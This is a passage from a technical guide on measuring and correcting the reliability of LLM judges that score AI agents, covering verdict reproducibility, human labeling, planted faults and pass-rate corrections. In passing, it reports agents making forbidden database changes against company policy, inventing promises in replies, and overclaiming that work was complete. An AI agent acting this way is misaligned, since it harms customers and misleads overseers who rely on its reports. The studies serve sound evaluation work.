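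Neither experiment included a reference solution, so it is unknown whether one would reduce this anchoring. A reference would give the judge something else to base its score on, but judges can anchor to references too. Leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is simpler and more reliable. If an agent first sends Ana the fare in kroner and then corrects it, the second judge can score the new trajectory against the reference without seeing the first score.

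## How far verdicts can be reproduced

A judge can pass Candidate D today and fail it tomorrow, given exactly the same text both times. Self-agreement is the share of cases in which a judge repeats its verdict on the same input. It depends on how the software picks each word, how busy the servers are, and whether the software or the model has changed between runs.

### Sampling temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. At temperature 1, the software uses these probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures raise the chance of drawing the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely one.

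*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested two small OpenAI judges on 29 pairs of answers that were close in quality. Each judge compared every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and ten times at temperature 0. GPT-4o-mini's verdict differed from its majority verdict for the same pair in 13.3% of trials at temperature 1 and 2.8% at temperature 0. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 13.9% and 7.9%. A few pairs accounted for much of this disagreement. At temperature 1, the median pair had 4% to 6% of verdicts against the majority, but each judge had eight pairs with more than 20%. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, so some of these changes are position effects rather than random variation.

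*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each without changing the prompt. It measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but allows more than two ratings. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, reached 0.79 when deciding whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, but only 0.56 when comparing chatbot conversations, where it gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the conversations. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.33 and 0.27 on the two tasks.

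They also compared the summary verdicts with human labels. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Average single run | No random sampling | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

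In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, turning off sampling lowers accuracy by at most 0.7 points. They conclude that it hurts accuracy, but the loss is no larger than the usual variation between single runs. Voting improves accuracy more clearly, by 1.2 to 2.5 points, but takes three times as many calls.

An average can hide changes in individual verdicts, which may be why temperature had so little effect on alignment in AgentJudgeBench.

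### Differences at temperature zero

Hosted models often produce different texts from the same prompt, even at temperature 0, where the text should be the same. One reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101.

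A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the batch size depends on how many requests are arriving. When the batch size changes, the software may group the same additions differently, which can slightly change the results. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the reply can then diverge. In a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified varying load as the main reason identical requests get different replies. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a software vendor's article about this work, reports 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs. All the outputs matched with software whose arithmetic doesn't depend on batch size, at an overhead of about 34%. People who run an open-weight judge themselves can use such software,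 but customers of a hosted model usually can't choose what the provider runs.

Two explanations of C's wrong date can use different words and both end in "fail", so *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured the verdicts themselves. Four judges on Google's cloud platform, all at temperature 0, compared stored answers from ten models with a baseline model's answers. Each judge made every comparison ten times. The table shows how often two of the ten runs gave different verdicts on the same comparison, for two sets of chatbot prompts.

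| Judge | Arena-Hard, 500 prompts | AlpacaEval 2, 805 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | Not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

These rates may be too low because Ayyagari didn't disable caching, so providers may have returned stored replies instead of running the model again. Caching could also explain part of the gap between Haiku and the other judges.

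Most verdicts never changed between runs. On Arena-Hard, Gemini changed its verdict at least once on 12.5% of the comparisons, and two runs disagreed 39.6% of the time on those comparisons. Much of this variation averaged out, and the same five models came top in all ten of Gemini's runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable. The three models it ranked highest differed in more than half of all pairs of runs, because some models were almost tied.

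*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports repeat-run figures for a stronger judge and for agents' work. Claude Opus 4.8 assessed 774 runs in which an agent had completed only part of a review, and decided whether the agent had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed that the review was complete. The judge assessed each run eight times on identical input and gave the same verdict all eight times on 91.1% of runs. A single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time. In 43 of the 69 runs with split verdicts, the disagreement was over whether the agent had failed to mention the gap or had claimed complete coverage. Resampling the verdicts changed every headline rate by less than one percentage point.

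### Updates, prompts and replacements

The software that runs a judge model also changes over months, and a newer version can alter the judge's verdicts. One of Mohammadi's judges flagged four types of fault at rates of 34–76% before such an update and 20–26% after it, with the same prompt.

A provider can change how it runs a hosted model without changing the version label, so the user may not know that anything has changed. Ayyagari requested each judge by its general name rather than a dated version. The platform reported the same version throughout, but that doesn't rule out such a change. Providers also withdraw models. Ayyagari had planned to include an older Gemini Pro model, but it disappeared from the platform during the study. Verma and colleagues describe the hosted version of GPT-5.4 they used as non-reproducible.

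Even a small change in the judge's version can shift scores. When Ayyagari switched the judge from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, about 5 of the 45 pairs of models changed order on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the average score for the same answers fell from 8.33 to 7.64 out of 10. If a benchmark's makers scored last year's agents with the first judge and this year's with the second, they could mistake stricter scoring for a decline in the agents.

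Rewording a prompt can also change verdicts. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tested it on ten questions. The judges' majority verdict changed in 25% of cases. Each majority came from 20 trials, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it when answers are nearly equal in quality.

The program that extracts the verdict can matter just as much. In one of Ayyagari's pilot tests, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no readable verdict because they reached the length limit first. Ayyagari attributes this to repetitive text, brought on by an unusually small allowance for reasoning. Requiring a structured reply with a separate verdict field nearly eliminated the problem. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks and an otherwise perfect judge produces unreadable replies 24% of the time, at random. The reported success rate will be 0.76 × 60% = 45.6% if the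 program counts these replies as fails, and about 60% if it leaves them out.

Replacing a judge that is no longer available usually changes more verdicts than rerunning the old one would. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of the questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The average kappa between AgentJudgeBench's judges was 0.42 when they had the reference. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked about 8 of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders on Arena-Hard.

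Ayyagari also listed 15 expected rankings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Gemini reproduced 12 of them in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them. Gemini was the only judge to rank Gemini 2.5 Pro above Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, which could be a preference for its own answers. But a length limit had cut off about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers, and the judges may have differed in how they treated incomplete answers.

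### High self-agreement with low accuracy

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) shows how little self-agreement can reveal about accuracy. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, handled requests from simulated customers in the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. They attempted 90 tasks three times under each of four sets of safeguards, which makes 90 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 2,160 runs. Four evaluators scored every run:

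- **End-state scoring:** the benchmark's own program compared the final database and the agent's actions with stored correct ones.
- **LLM judge:** GPT-4.1-mini read the conversation and tool calls, but saw no reference and no company policy.
- **LLM judge with policy:** the same judge also received the company's rules.
- **Change check:** a simple program compared whether the agent should have changed the database with whether it did.

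In one run, a customer asked the agent to cancel a reservation, and the agent did so even though the airline's policy didn't allow it. The conversation ended politely, and the LLM judge passed the run. The end-state program failed it because the database was wrong, and the change check failed it because the agent should have changed nothing.

Im called the LLM judge twice on each run at temperature 0.4, and the two verdicts matched 98.2% of the time. But the judge agreed with the end-state scoring program on only 56.2% of the runs. It passed 929 of the 1,007 runs that the program failed, and failed only 17 that the program passed. Overall, the judge passed 95.6% of the runs, while the program passed 53.4%.

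Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) is about 0.8 between the judge's two calls but only about 0.07 between the judge and the end-state program.

To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague independently labeled 120 runs without seeing any automatic verdicts, then resolved their disagreements. The percentages below estimate the results for all 2,160 runs. The last column counts the 11 labeled runs in which the agent made a change it should not have made.

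| Evaluator | Agreement with people on task success | False passes, share of all runs | False fails, share of all runs | Forbidden changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state scoring | 81.8% | 7.0% | 11.2% | 0 of 11 |
| LLM judge | 58.4% | 39.9% | 1.8% | 11 of 11 |
| LLM judge with policy | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.0% | 11 of 11 |
| Change check | 76.6% | 21.6% | 1.9% | 0 of 11 |

It was harder to judge whether the agent had followed company policy. The two people initially agreed on 65% of the runs, and on 74% after they clarified the criterion. None of the four evaluators matched the final policy labels better than labeling every run compliant would have.

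The LLM judge's input omitted parts of long conversations, but showing it the full text made little difference, and it still accepted 10 of the 11 forbidden changes. Using a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, helped more. With the full text and no policy, Sol accepted 6 of the forbidden changes and agreed with people on task success in 73.7% of the runs, compared with 60.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. With the policy added, Sol rejected all 11 forbidden changes, but the number of runs it failed among the 55 that people considered correct in every respect rose from 11 to 40. Sol was also slightly less consistent than GPT-4.1-mini. Over both prompts, its two calls disagreed in 11 of 240 cases, compared with 4 of 240.

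The safeguards, which used another model to check changes before the agent made them, didn't significantly reduce forbidden changes. Im traced two cases in which the checking model rejected valid requests because the software had cut the order status or the customer's authentication from the model's input.

Im's judge had no reference, so the 56.2% doesn't estimate how well a reference-based judge would do. A reference showing that the agent should leave the reservation unchanged would have given the judge a fact it lacked. The change check used that kind of fact and caught all 11 forbidden changes.

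But giving a judge a reference doesn't make self-agreement better evidence of accuracy. If a judge fails candidate D on every run for omitting the reference's currency conversion, its verdicts agree perfectly but are all wrong. A mistake in the reference can cause equally consistent errors. Norman and colleagues found a similar problem in pairwise judging, where Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 0.95 for reliability over repeated runs despite strongly favoring the answer in one position. None of these repeat-run studies compares the same judge with and without a reference, so it is unknown whether a reference makes verdicts more repeatable.

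### How much noise the judge adds

Self-agreement can be converted into an error margin for a benchmark's result. Suppose a judge has a usual verdict on every run and departs from it independently with probability f. Two verdicts differ if exactly one of them departs from the usual verdict, so a self-agreement of 98.2% means that

2f(1 − f) = 0.018, so f is about 0.9%

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a measured rate. For a pass rate over 200 tasks, the judge's contribution is

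√(f(1 − f) / 200) = √(0.009 / 200) = 0.0067, or about 0.7 percentage points

The choice of tasks adds more. If an agent would pass 60% of all the tasks that the benchmark could have included, a random selection of 200 gives a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points

The combined error is still about 3.5 points, because the larger source accounts for most of it. A judge that disagreed with itself in 9.7% of cases, as Sonnet 4.5 did on AlpacaEval, would contribute about 1.6 points. These figures hold even if a few borderline tasks cause all the changes, as long as a change on one task doesn't make a change on another more likely. A software update breaks that condition because it can shift many verdicts in the same direction.

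Running the judge five times and averaging the results would reduce the judge's 0.7 points to 0.3 but leave the 3.5 points from the choice of tasks unchanged. Using 800 tasks instead of 200 would cut the 3.5 points to about 1.7. Ayyagari's results fit this pattern. In Gemini's Arena-Hard ranking, 6 of the 9 pairs of neighboring models were too close to separate statistically, and a perfectly repeatable judge would not have changed that number. Ayyagari still recommends at least five runs, partly because small differences between two models can depend on a few unstable verdicts.

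The smaller figure applies when checking whether a result can be repeated, because judging the same 200 runs again doesn't change the choice of tasks. The two pass rates should usually be within about two points of each other. A difference of five points would suggest that the model, the software or the prompt has changed.

Neither figure includes systematic error. In Im's study, the judge's pass rate was 42 points higher than the rate under end-state scoring, and averaging more calls to the same judge would not have closed the gap.

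### What to record

To make a score repeatable, a benchmark's makers need to keep more than the judge's name and the final percentage:

| Record | What it should include |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider and dates of use, plus the serving software and hardware for a model they run themselves |
| Prompt | The complete text for each run, including tool descriptions and any cuts to the trajectory |
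| References | The version used for each task, since a correction can change old scores |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limits and number of calls |
| Scoring rules | How the program extracts verdicts and handles ties and unreadable replies |
| Raw verdicts | Every complete reply, including those that the program couldn't read |

Some settings may not be available. Im could not set a temperature for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, so the record should show that the provider's default applied.

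Raw verdicts let researchers test a different scoring rule without calling the judge again. Im's main rule counted a run as a pass if the judge's two calls disagreed. Im used the stored verdicts to rescore the 120 labeled runs, first counting these ties as fails and then using only the first call. Neither rule changed any estimated rate of agreement with people by more than 1.8 points.

If the original judge is no longer available, its stored verdicts still document the old score, but they can't show how that judge would score a new agent. To compare old and new agents, the benchmark's makers can have a replacement judge score the new agents' trajectories and rescore the old agents' stored ones. This can be cheap. For example, Im paid $6.96 to have GPT-5.6 Sol judge the 120 labeled runs twice with each of two prompts.

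## Testing a judge and correcting its scores

Running a judge twice shows whether its verdicts repeat, and swapping the order of two candidates shows whether position affects the verdict. Neither test shows how often the judge is right. To measure that, a benchmark's makers need runs whose correct verdicts they already know. They can get these by having people label a sample of real runs or by planting errors in correct ones. They can then use the judge's error rates to correct the agents' scores.

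### Choosing runs for people to label

A random sample usually contains few correct solutions that, like D, differ from the reference. Suppose an agent solves 60% of its tasks, and one in ten of its correct solutions differs from the reference. A random sample of 100 runs would contain about six such solutions. If the judge wrongly failed half of them, its agreement with people would fall by only three percentage points, and the benchmark's makers might not notice.

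It is better to look for these runs deliberately. A program can list every run whose calls differ from the reference, and people can label more of those. Runs on which two scoring methods disagree are also informative. Im chose the 120 runs for human labeling based on their domain, the safeguards in use and which evaluators disagreed.

A sample like this contains too many difficult runs, so each run needs a weight for the number of runs it represents. Suppose a judge and a program agree on 900 runs and disagree on 100, and people label 50 from each group. They find that the judge was wrong on 2 of the first 50 and 25 of the second. Its error rate in the sample is 27%, but the estimate for all 1,000 runs is much lower:

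0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 50% = 8.6%

The annotators shouldn't see the judge's verdicts, which could influence theirs. Im also withheld the benchmark's stored answers. Annotators who see only the reference solution may reject D for the same reason a judge does, so at least some should work from the user's request and the tool descriptions alone.

### How many labels a test needs

The 95% margin of error for an error rate e, measured on m labeled solutions, is roughly

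1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / m)

If a judge fails 10% of correct solutions, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 138 correct solutions, and measuring it to within 10 points takes about 35. The makers need that many from each group they want to examine separately. To measure within 5 points how often the judge fails solutions like D, they would need about 138 correct solutions that depart from the reference, and Sun and colleagues had 54.

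### When people disagree

Human labels can be wrong too, which limits what testing a judge against them can show. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts independently labeled the same 100 runs, 20 from each of five agents. They didn't see the judges' verdicts, but they had the judge's instructions, the criteria for completing each task and the changes to the database. Comparing a judge's verdicts with these labels shows how well it applies its criteria, but is less likely to reveal a mistake in the criteria, because the experts used them too.

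Pairs of the three experts agreed on an average of 89.3% of the 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.78. This implies that all three agreed on 84 runs and split two to one on the other 16. The majority passed 44 runs. The researchers then compared four judges with the majority's labels.

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Wrong runs passed | Correct runs failed | Runs passed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
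| Qwen 3.5-397B | 87% | 10 of 56 | 3 of 44 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 2 of 56 | 12 of 44 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 84% | 9 of 56 | 7 of 44 | 46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80% | 2 of 56 | 18 of 44 | 28 |

Qwen and Claude have almost the same agreement, but Qwen overrates the agents and Claude underrates them. The researchers chose Claude because it rarely passes a wrong run.

The 16 split runs make small differences between judges hard to interpret, because one changed vote would have reversed the label on any of them. On average, each expert matched the majority on about 95% of the runs, partly because the majority included their own vote. All four judges scored well below that. But if a judge had scored 95%, this study couldn't have shown whether it was better or worse than a typical expert.

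Evaluators can check whether disputed labels matter by leaving them out. Im's two annotators independently agreed about task success on 101 of the 120 runs. On those runs, the end-state program and the simple change check still matched the human labels better than the LLM judge did.

### Planting errors in correct runs

A researcher who plants errors doesn't need human labels, because they already know which runs are faulty and where. In trajectory-judge, Mohammadi started from a script that handles refund requests correctly. A program changed one step of a correct run and then executed the altered list of calls, so the tool results were real. This produced 50 runs for each of six faults. Adding 100 unaltered ("clean") runs brought the test set to 400.

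Qwen2.5-14B, a small open-weight model, judged them with two different prompts. One included the customer's request and the agent's reply, while the other included the whole trajectory and told the model to check every step. Both prompts included the refund desk's written procedure, but neither included a reference solution.

| Planted fault | Does the reply change? | Flagged from the reply alone | Flagged when checking each step |
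|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of reading the policy | No | 34% | 100% |
| Requests the policy for an invented product code | No | 34% | 100% |
| Issues a refund without checking eligibility | No | 74% | 100% |
| Refunds the wrong amount | No | 76% | 100% |
| Stops before finishing | Yes | 100% | 96% |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 50% | 18% |
| None (clean runs) | – | 33% | 0% |

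The judge that saw only the reply seems to have caught about three quarters of the refund faults. But the reply was identical in the faulty run and the clean one, so it can't have detected anything. To expose this, Mohammadi pairs each faulty run with its clean original:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

Paired discrimination was zero for all four faults that leave the reply unchanged. The judge flagged certain kinds of reply whether or not the run contained a fault. For example, it flagged 13 of 17 correct full-price refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent had escalated an expired, non-refundable or mismatched order. The program could plant the two faults with the highest flag rates only in refund cases. After the software update lowered these rates to 20–26%, paired discrimination was still zero.

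When the same model saw the full trajectory and was instructed to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, so its paired discrimination was 1. The instruction accounted for part of the improvement. In a later test, the judge saw every step but had to assess only the reply. It still flagged all 100 faulty refunds, but only 32 of the 50 invented codes and 6 of the 50 repeated lookups.

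Comparing faulty runs with clean ones also exposes a judge that flags everything. An 8-billion-parameter model caught 99% of the faults, but it flagged all 100 clean runs too.

A judge that raises no false alarms in 100 clean runs could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. That matters when faults are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, the step-checking judge would catch about 43 of them, but at a 3.6% false-alarm rate it would also flag about 34 of the 950 correct runs.

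The judge's main weakness was in checking the agent's reply. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared in the trajectory. The judge went through all the steps and passed the run. Of four versions of the invented promise, the judge caught an apology with a voucher all 8 times, but caught the other three versions in only 1 of 42 runs. A majority vote of three samples didn't help, because in most cases all three missed the promise.

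A similar test for reference-based judges should include clean runs that differ from the reference. If every planted fault is in a copy of the reference, the judge can find it by comparing the two texts. Candidates D and F make a better pair, since they differ only in the `currency` argument. A judge that rejects both has caught the error in F but has also rejected D, which is correct, so its paired discrimination on this pair is zero.

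### Planted errors and an agent's own

Ma and colleagues' tests of tool arguments suggested that real errors are harder to recognize than planted ones. The runs in which Qwen2.5-14B acted as Mohammadi's agent suggest the same. The rule checker found faults in 13 of the 60 runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged only 6 of these, compared with 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same session.

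The agent's replies probably explain much of the gap. In the planted version, the agent tells the customer that it is looking into the request and will get back to them. The agent in the seven runs that the judge missed stopped after looking up the order, but sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. The same model was both agent and judge, which may also have made its own mistakes harder to detect.

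Planting an error can also leave clues that give it away. In 75 runs, the program made the agent's refund too large but left the correct amount in the reply. A judge that compared the two would notice the mismatch, but an agent that made this error itself would probably have reported the amount it refunded. Planted errors are therefore useful for finding the kinds of errors a judge can't detect, but they don't show how often it will miss the errors that agents really make.

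### Correcting a pass rate

Labeled runs give two rates: sensitivity, which is another name for recall on correct solutions, and specificity, the share of wrong solutions that the judge fails. The judge's passes consist of correct solutions that it recognized and wrong ones that it missed:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

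true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

When Gemini 3 Pro judged Sun and colleagues' plans with the reference, its sensitivity was 0.971 and its specificity 0.857. If it passed 60% of another agent's plans, the corrected rate would be

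(0.600 + 0.857 − 1) / (0.971 + 0.857 − 1) = 0.457 / 0.828 = 55.2%

The correction can raise or lower an agent's score, depending on the agent's true success rate. This judge overstates success rates below about 83%, where wrong plans are common enough that its false passes outnumber its false fails, and understates rates above that.

### How certain the corrected rate is

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates, so their errors carry over to the result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues use this approximation:

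standard error = √(V + (1 − t)² × V₀ + t² × V₁) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here t is the corrected rate, and V, V₀ and V₁ are the variances of the observed rate, the specificity and the sensitivity. A rate r measured on k runs has variance r(1 − r) / k. Suppose the observed 60% comes from 200 tasks. With Sun and colleagues' 720 labeled plans, the standard error is 4.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval around the corrected rate of 55.2% is about 47% to 64%. With only 50 correct and 50 wrong labeled plans, the standard error would be 5.2 points.

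Most of this uncertainty comes from having only 200 tasks, and dividing by 0.828 makes it larger. With a weak judge whose sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the denominator would be 0.2, and the division would make every error five times as large.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues also show how many correct and how many wrong solutions to label. In this example, it would be best to label about three wrong plans for every two correct ones, because the judge makes more errors on the wrong ones. The makers don't know in advance which plans are correct, but they can label a small sample first and then look for more of the kind they need.

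In simulations with a judge of 0.9 sensitivity and 0.7 specificity, 95% intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true rate. Intervals based on the corrected rate, using 200 labels, contained it about 95% of the time. But if such a judge passed 70% of an agent's runs, the corrected interval from 200 labels would be about 16 points wide, even with unlimited runs to judge. Narrowing it to 10 points would take about 540 labels.

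Sometimes it is better to score the agent from the human labels alone. If a judge is equally accurate on correct and wrong solutions, that accuracy has to exceed about 85% before the corrected score can be more precise than the score from the labels. None of the seven judges that Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested on pairs of chatbot answers was good enough for this, although GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set.

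Correcting a judge's scores can change a benchmark's main conclusion. In MM-ToolSandBox, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 48.8% of the runs by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.5. The paper concludes that even the strongest models complete fewer than half of the tasks, but it also warns that the judge was too strict. Correcting the pass rate with the judge's error rates on the 100 labeled runs raises it to 65%, with an interval from about 52% to 84%. This assumes that the judge was as strict with Opus as it was on average across the five agents, and 20 labeled runs per agent are too few to confirm that.

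### Comparing two agents

If a judge's error rates are the same for two agents, its raw scores rank the agents correctly but understate the gap between them. With Gemini's error rates on the plans, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.3, and the correction would restore it to 10.

The method fails when the judge's rates differ between agents. Suppose two agents each solve 60% of their tasks. One follows the reference closely, and the judge passes 97.1% of its correct solutions. The other often takes shortcuts like D, and the judge passes only 85% of its correct solutions. The judge's specificity is 0.857 for both agents.

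| | Follows the reference | Takes shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% |
| Observed rate | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrected with the first agent's error rates | 60.0% | 51.2% |

The two agents are equally good, but their raw scores differ by 7.3 points, and the correction widens the gap to 8.8 because dividing by 0.828 also enlarges the judge's bias. A judge that favors related models can cause the same problem. In MM-ToolSandBox, Qwen agents' success rates were 6.8 points higher when Qwen 3.5-397B was the judge than when Gemini 3.0 Flash was, while other agents' rates were only 1.3 points higher.

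Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a more extreme case with real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the MMLU-Pro test, and Mistral Large judged the answers. The table shows Gemma's success rate minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
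| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. Mistral was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval was too wide to be useful.

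PPI++ was the only method to find the right direction in biology, though its estimate was about 10 points too high. It starts from the human pass rate on labeled runs by the agent in question and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate on the labeled runs)

The weight λ is smaller for a less accurate judge, so with a useless judge the estimate is the human pass rate. Suppose people pass 55% of an agent's labeled runs, the judge passes 62% of those runs and 60% of the unlabeled ones, and λ is 0.8. The estimate is then 55 + 0.8 × (60 − 62) = 53.4%.

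PPI++ needs new labels for every agent, and the labeled runs have to be representative of that agent's work. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that the basic version of this method is biased if the labeled runs have a different success rate from the unlabeled ones. The sensitivity and specificity correction avoids this bias and can reuse old labels, but only if the judge's error rates stay the same.

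Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each agent and reporting the difference with its interval. A clear difference, as in biology, rules out the shared correction, but the correction can also mislead when there is no clear difference. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma well behind when the two models were practically tied.

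### Adding fixed checks

Some of a judge's errors are easy for a program to prevent. Fixed checks work best for facts that must be true of every correct solution and for events that must never happen. For Ana's task, a program could apply three rules:

| Rule | Candidates that fail it |
|---|---|
| The agent sent exactly one email, and sent it to Ana | None |
| Before that email, a tool returned a direct fare from Oslo to Rome for 3 May | C |
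| The email's price matches a price in euros that a tool had already returned | B, F |

A, D and E pass all three, provided the program can read both date formats. The judge then assesses what the rules don't cover, such as whether the email is clear and whether a search limited to Fiumicino was good enough. A solution that breaks a rule should fail even if the judge approves it.

The rules mention facts rather than particular calls, because a rule that required `convert_currency` would fail D. Mohammadi's fixed-sequence rule had a similar problem, flagging runs whose only deviation was a repeated step. Makers can test their rules on every known correct solution, including unusual ones, before using them.

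Im's change check, a simple rule, caught the forbidden database changes that the LLM judge accepted, but it missed more than half of the runs in which the agent made the wrong decision about changing data. People found 53 such runs among the 120 labeled. The check caught 24 of them: the 11 forbidden changes and 13 cases where a required change was missing. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent was supposed to change something and did, but got the content or timing wrong. The check also wrongly failed 6 of the 67 runs in which the decision was right.

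Im recommends running such a check alongside an LLM judge but didn't test a rule for combining them. The judge would have to catch the errors in content and timing, but GPT-4.1-mini was poor at this. It caught at most 9 of the 53 wrong decisions, so together with the change check it could have caught no more than 33. GPT-5.6 Sol alone caught 34 when it judged without the company policy.

Mohammadi's results also show that the benefit of combining the two methods depends on whether they miss different faults. The rule checker caught every planted fault of four types and none of the other two, the repeated lookup and the invented promise. Failing a run whenever either the rule checker or the step-checking judge flagged it would catch 259 of the 300 faults, only two more than the judge alone. The judge also missed most of the invented promises. A separate check that compares each claim in the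 reply with the tool results might catch them, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

The judge is also still needed when a program checks the database. In MM-ToolSandBox, a program scores how closely the final database matches the expected one. Among runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1, the judge marked 48% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 52% of GPT-5.4's as failures, often because the agent had misread a detail or made an unwanted change. The judge was strict, so some of those verdicts were probably wrong.

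Adding checks changes the error rates, so the makers have to measure sensitivity and specificity again for the whole procedure. Suppose they add rules to a judge with Gemini's rates on the plans. The rules catch half of the wrong solutions that the judge would pass, but also reject 1% of the correct solutions it would pass. Sensitivity falls from 0.971 to 0.961, and specificity rises from 0.857 to about 0.929. Before any correction, an agent with a true success rate of 55.2% would then score 56.3%, compared with 60% without the rules.
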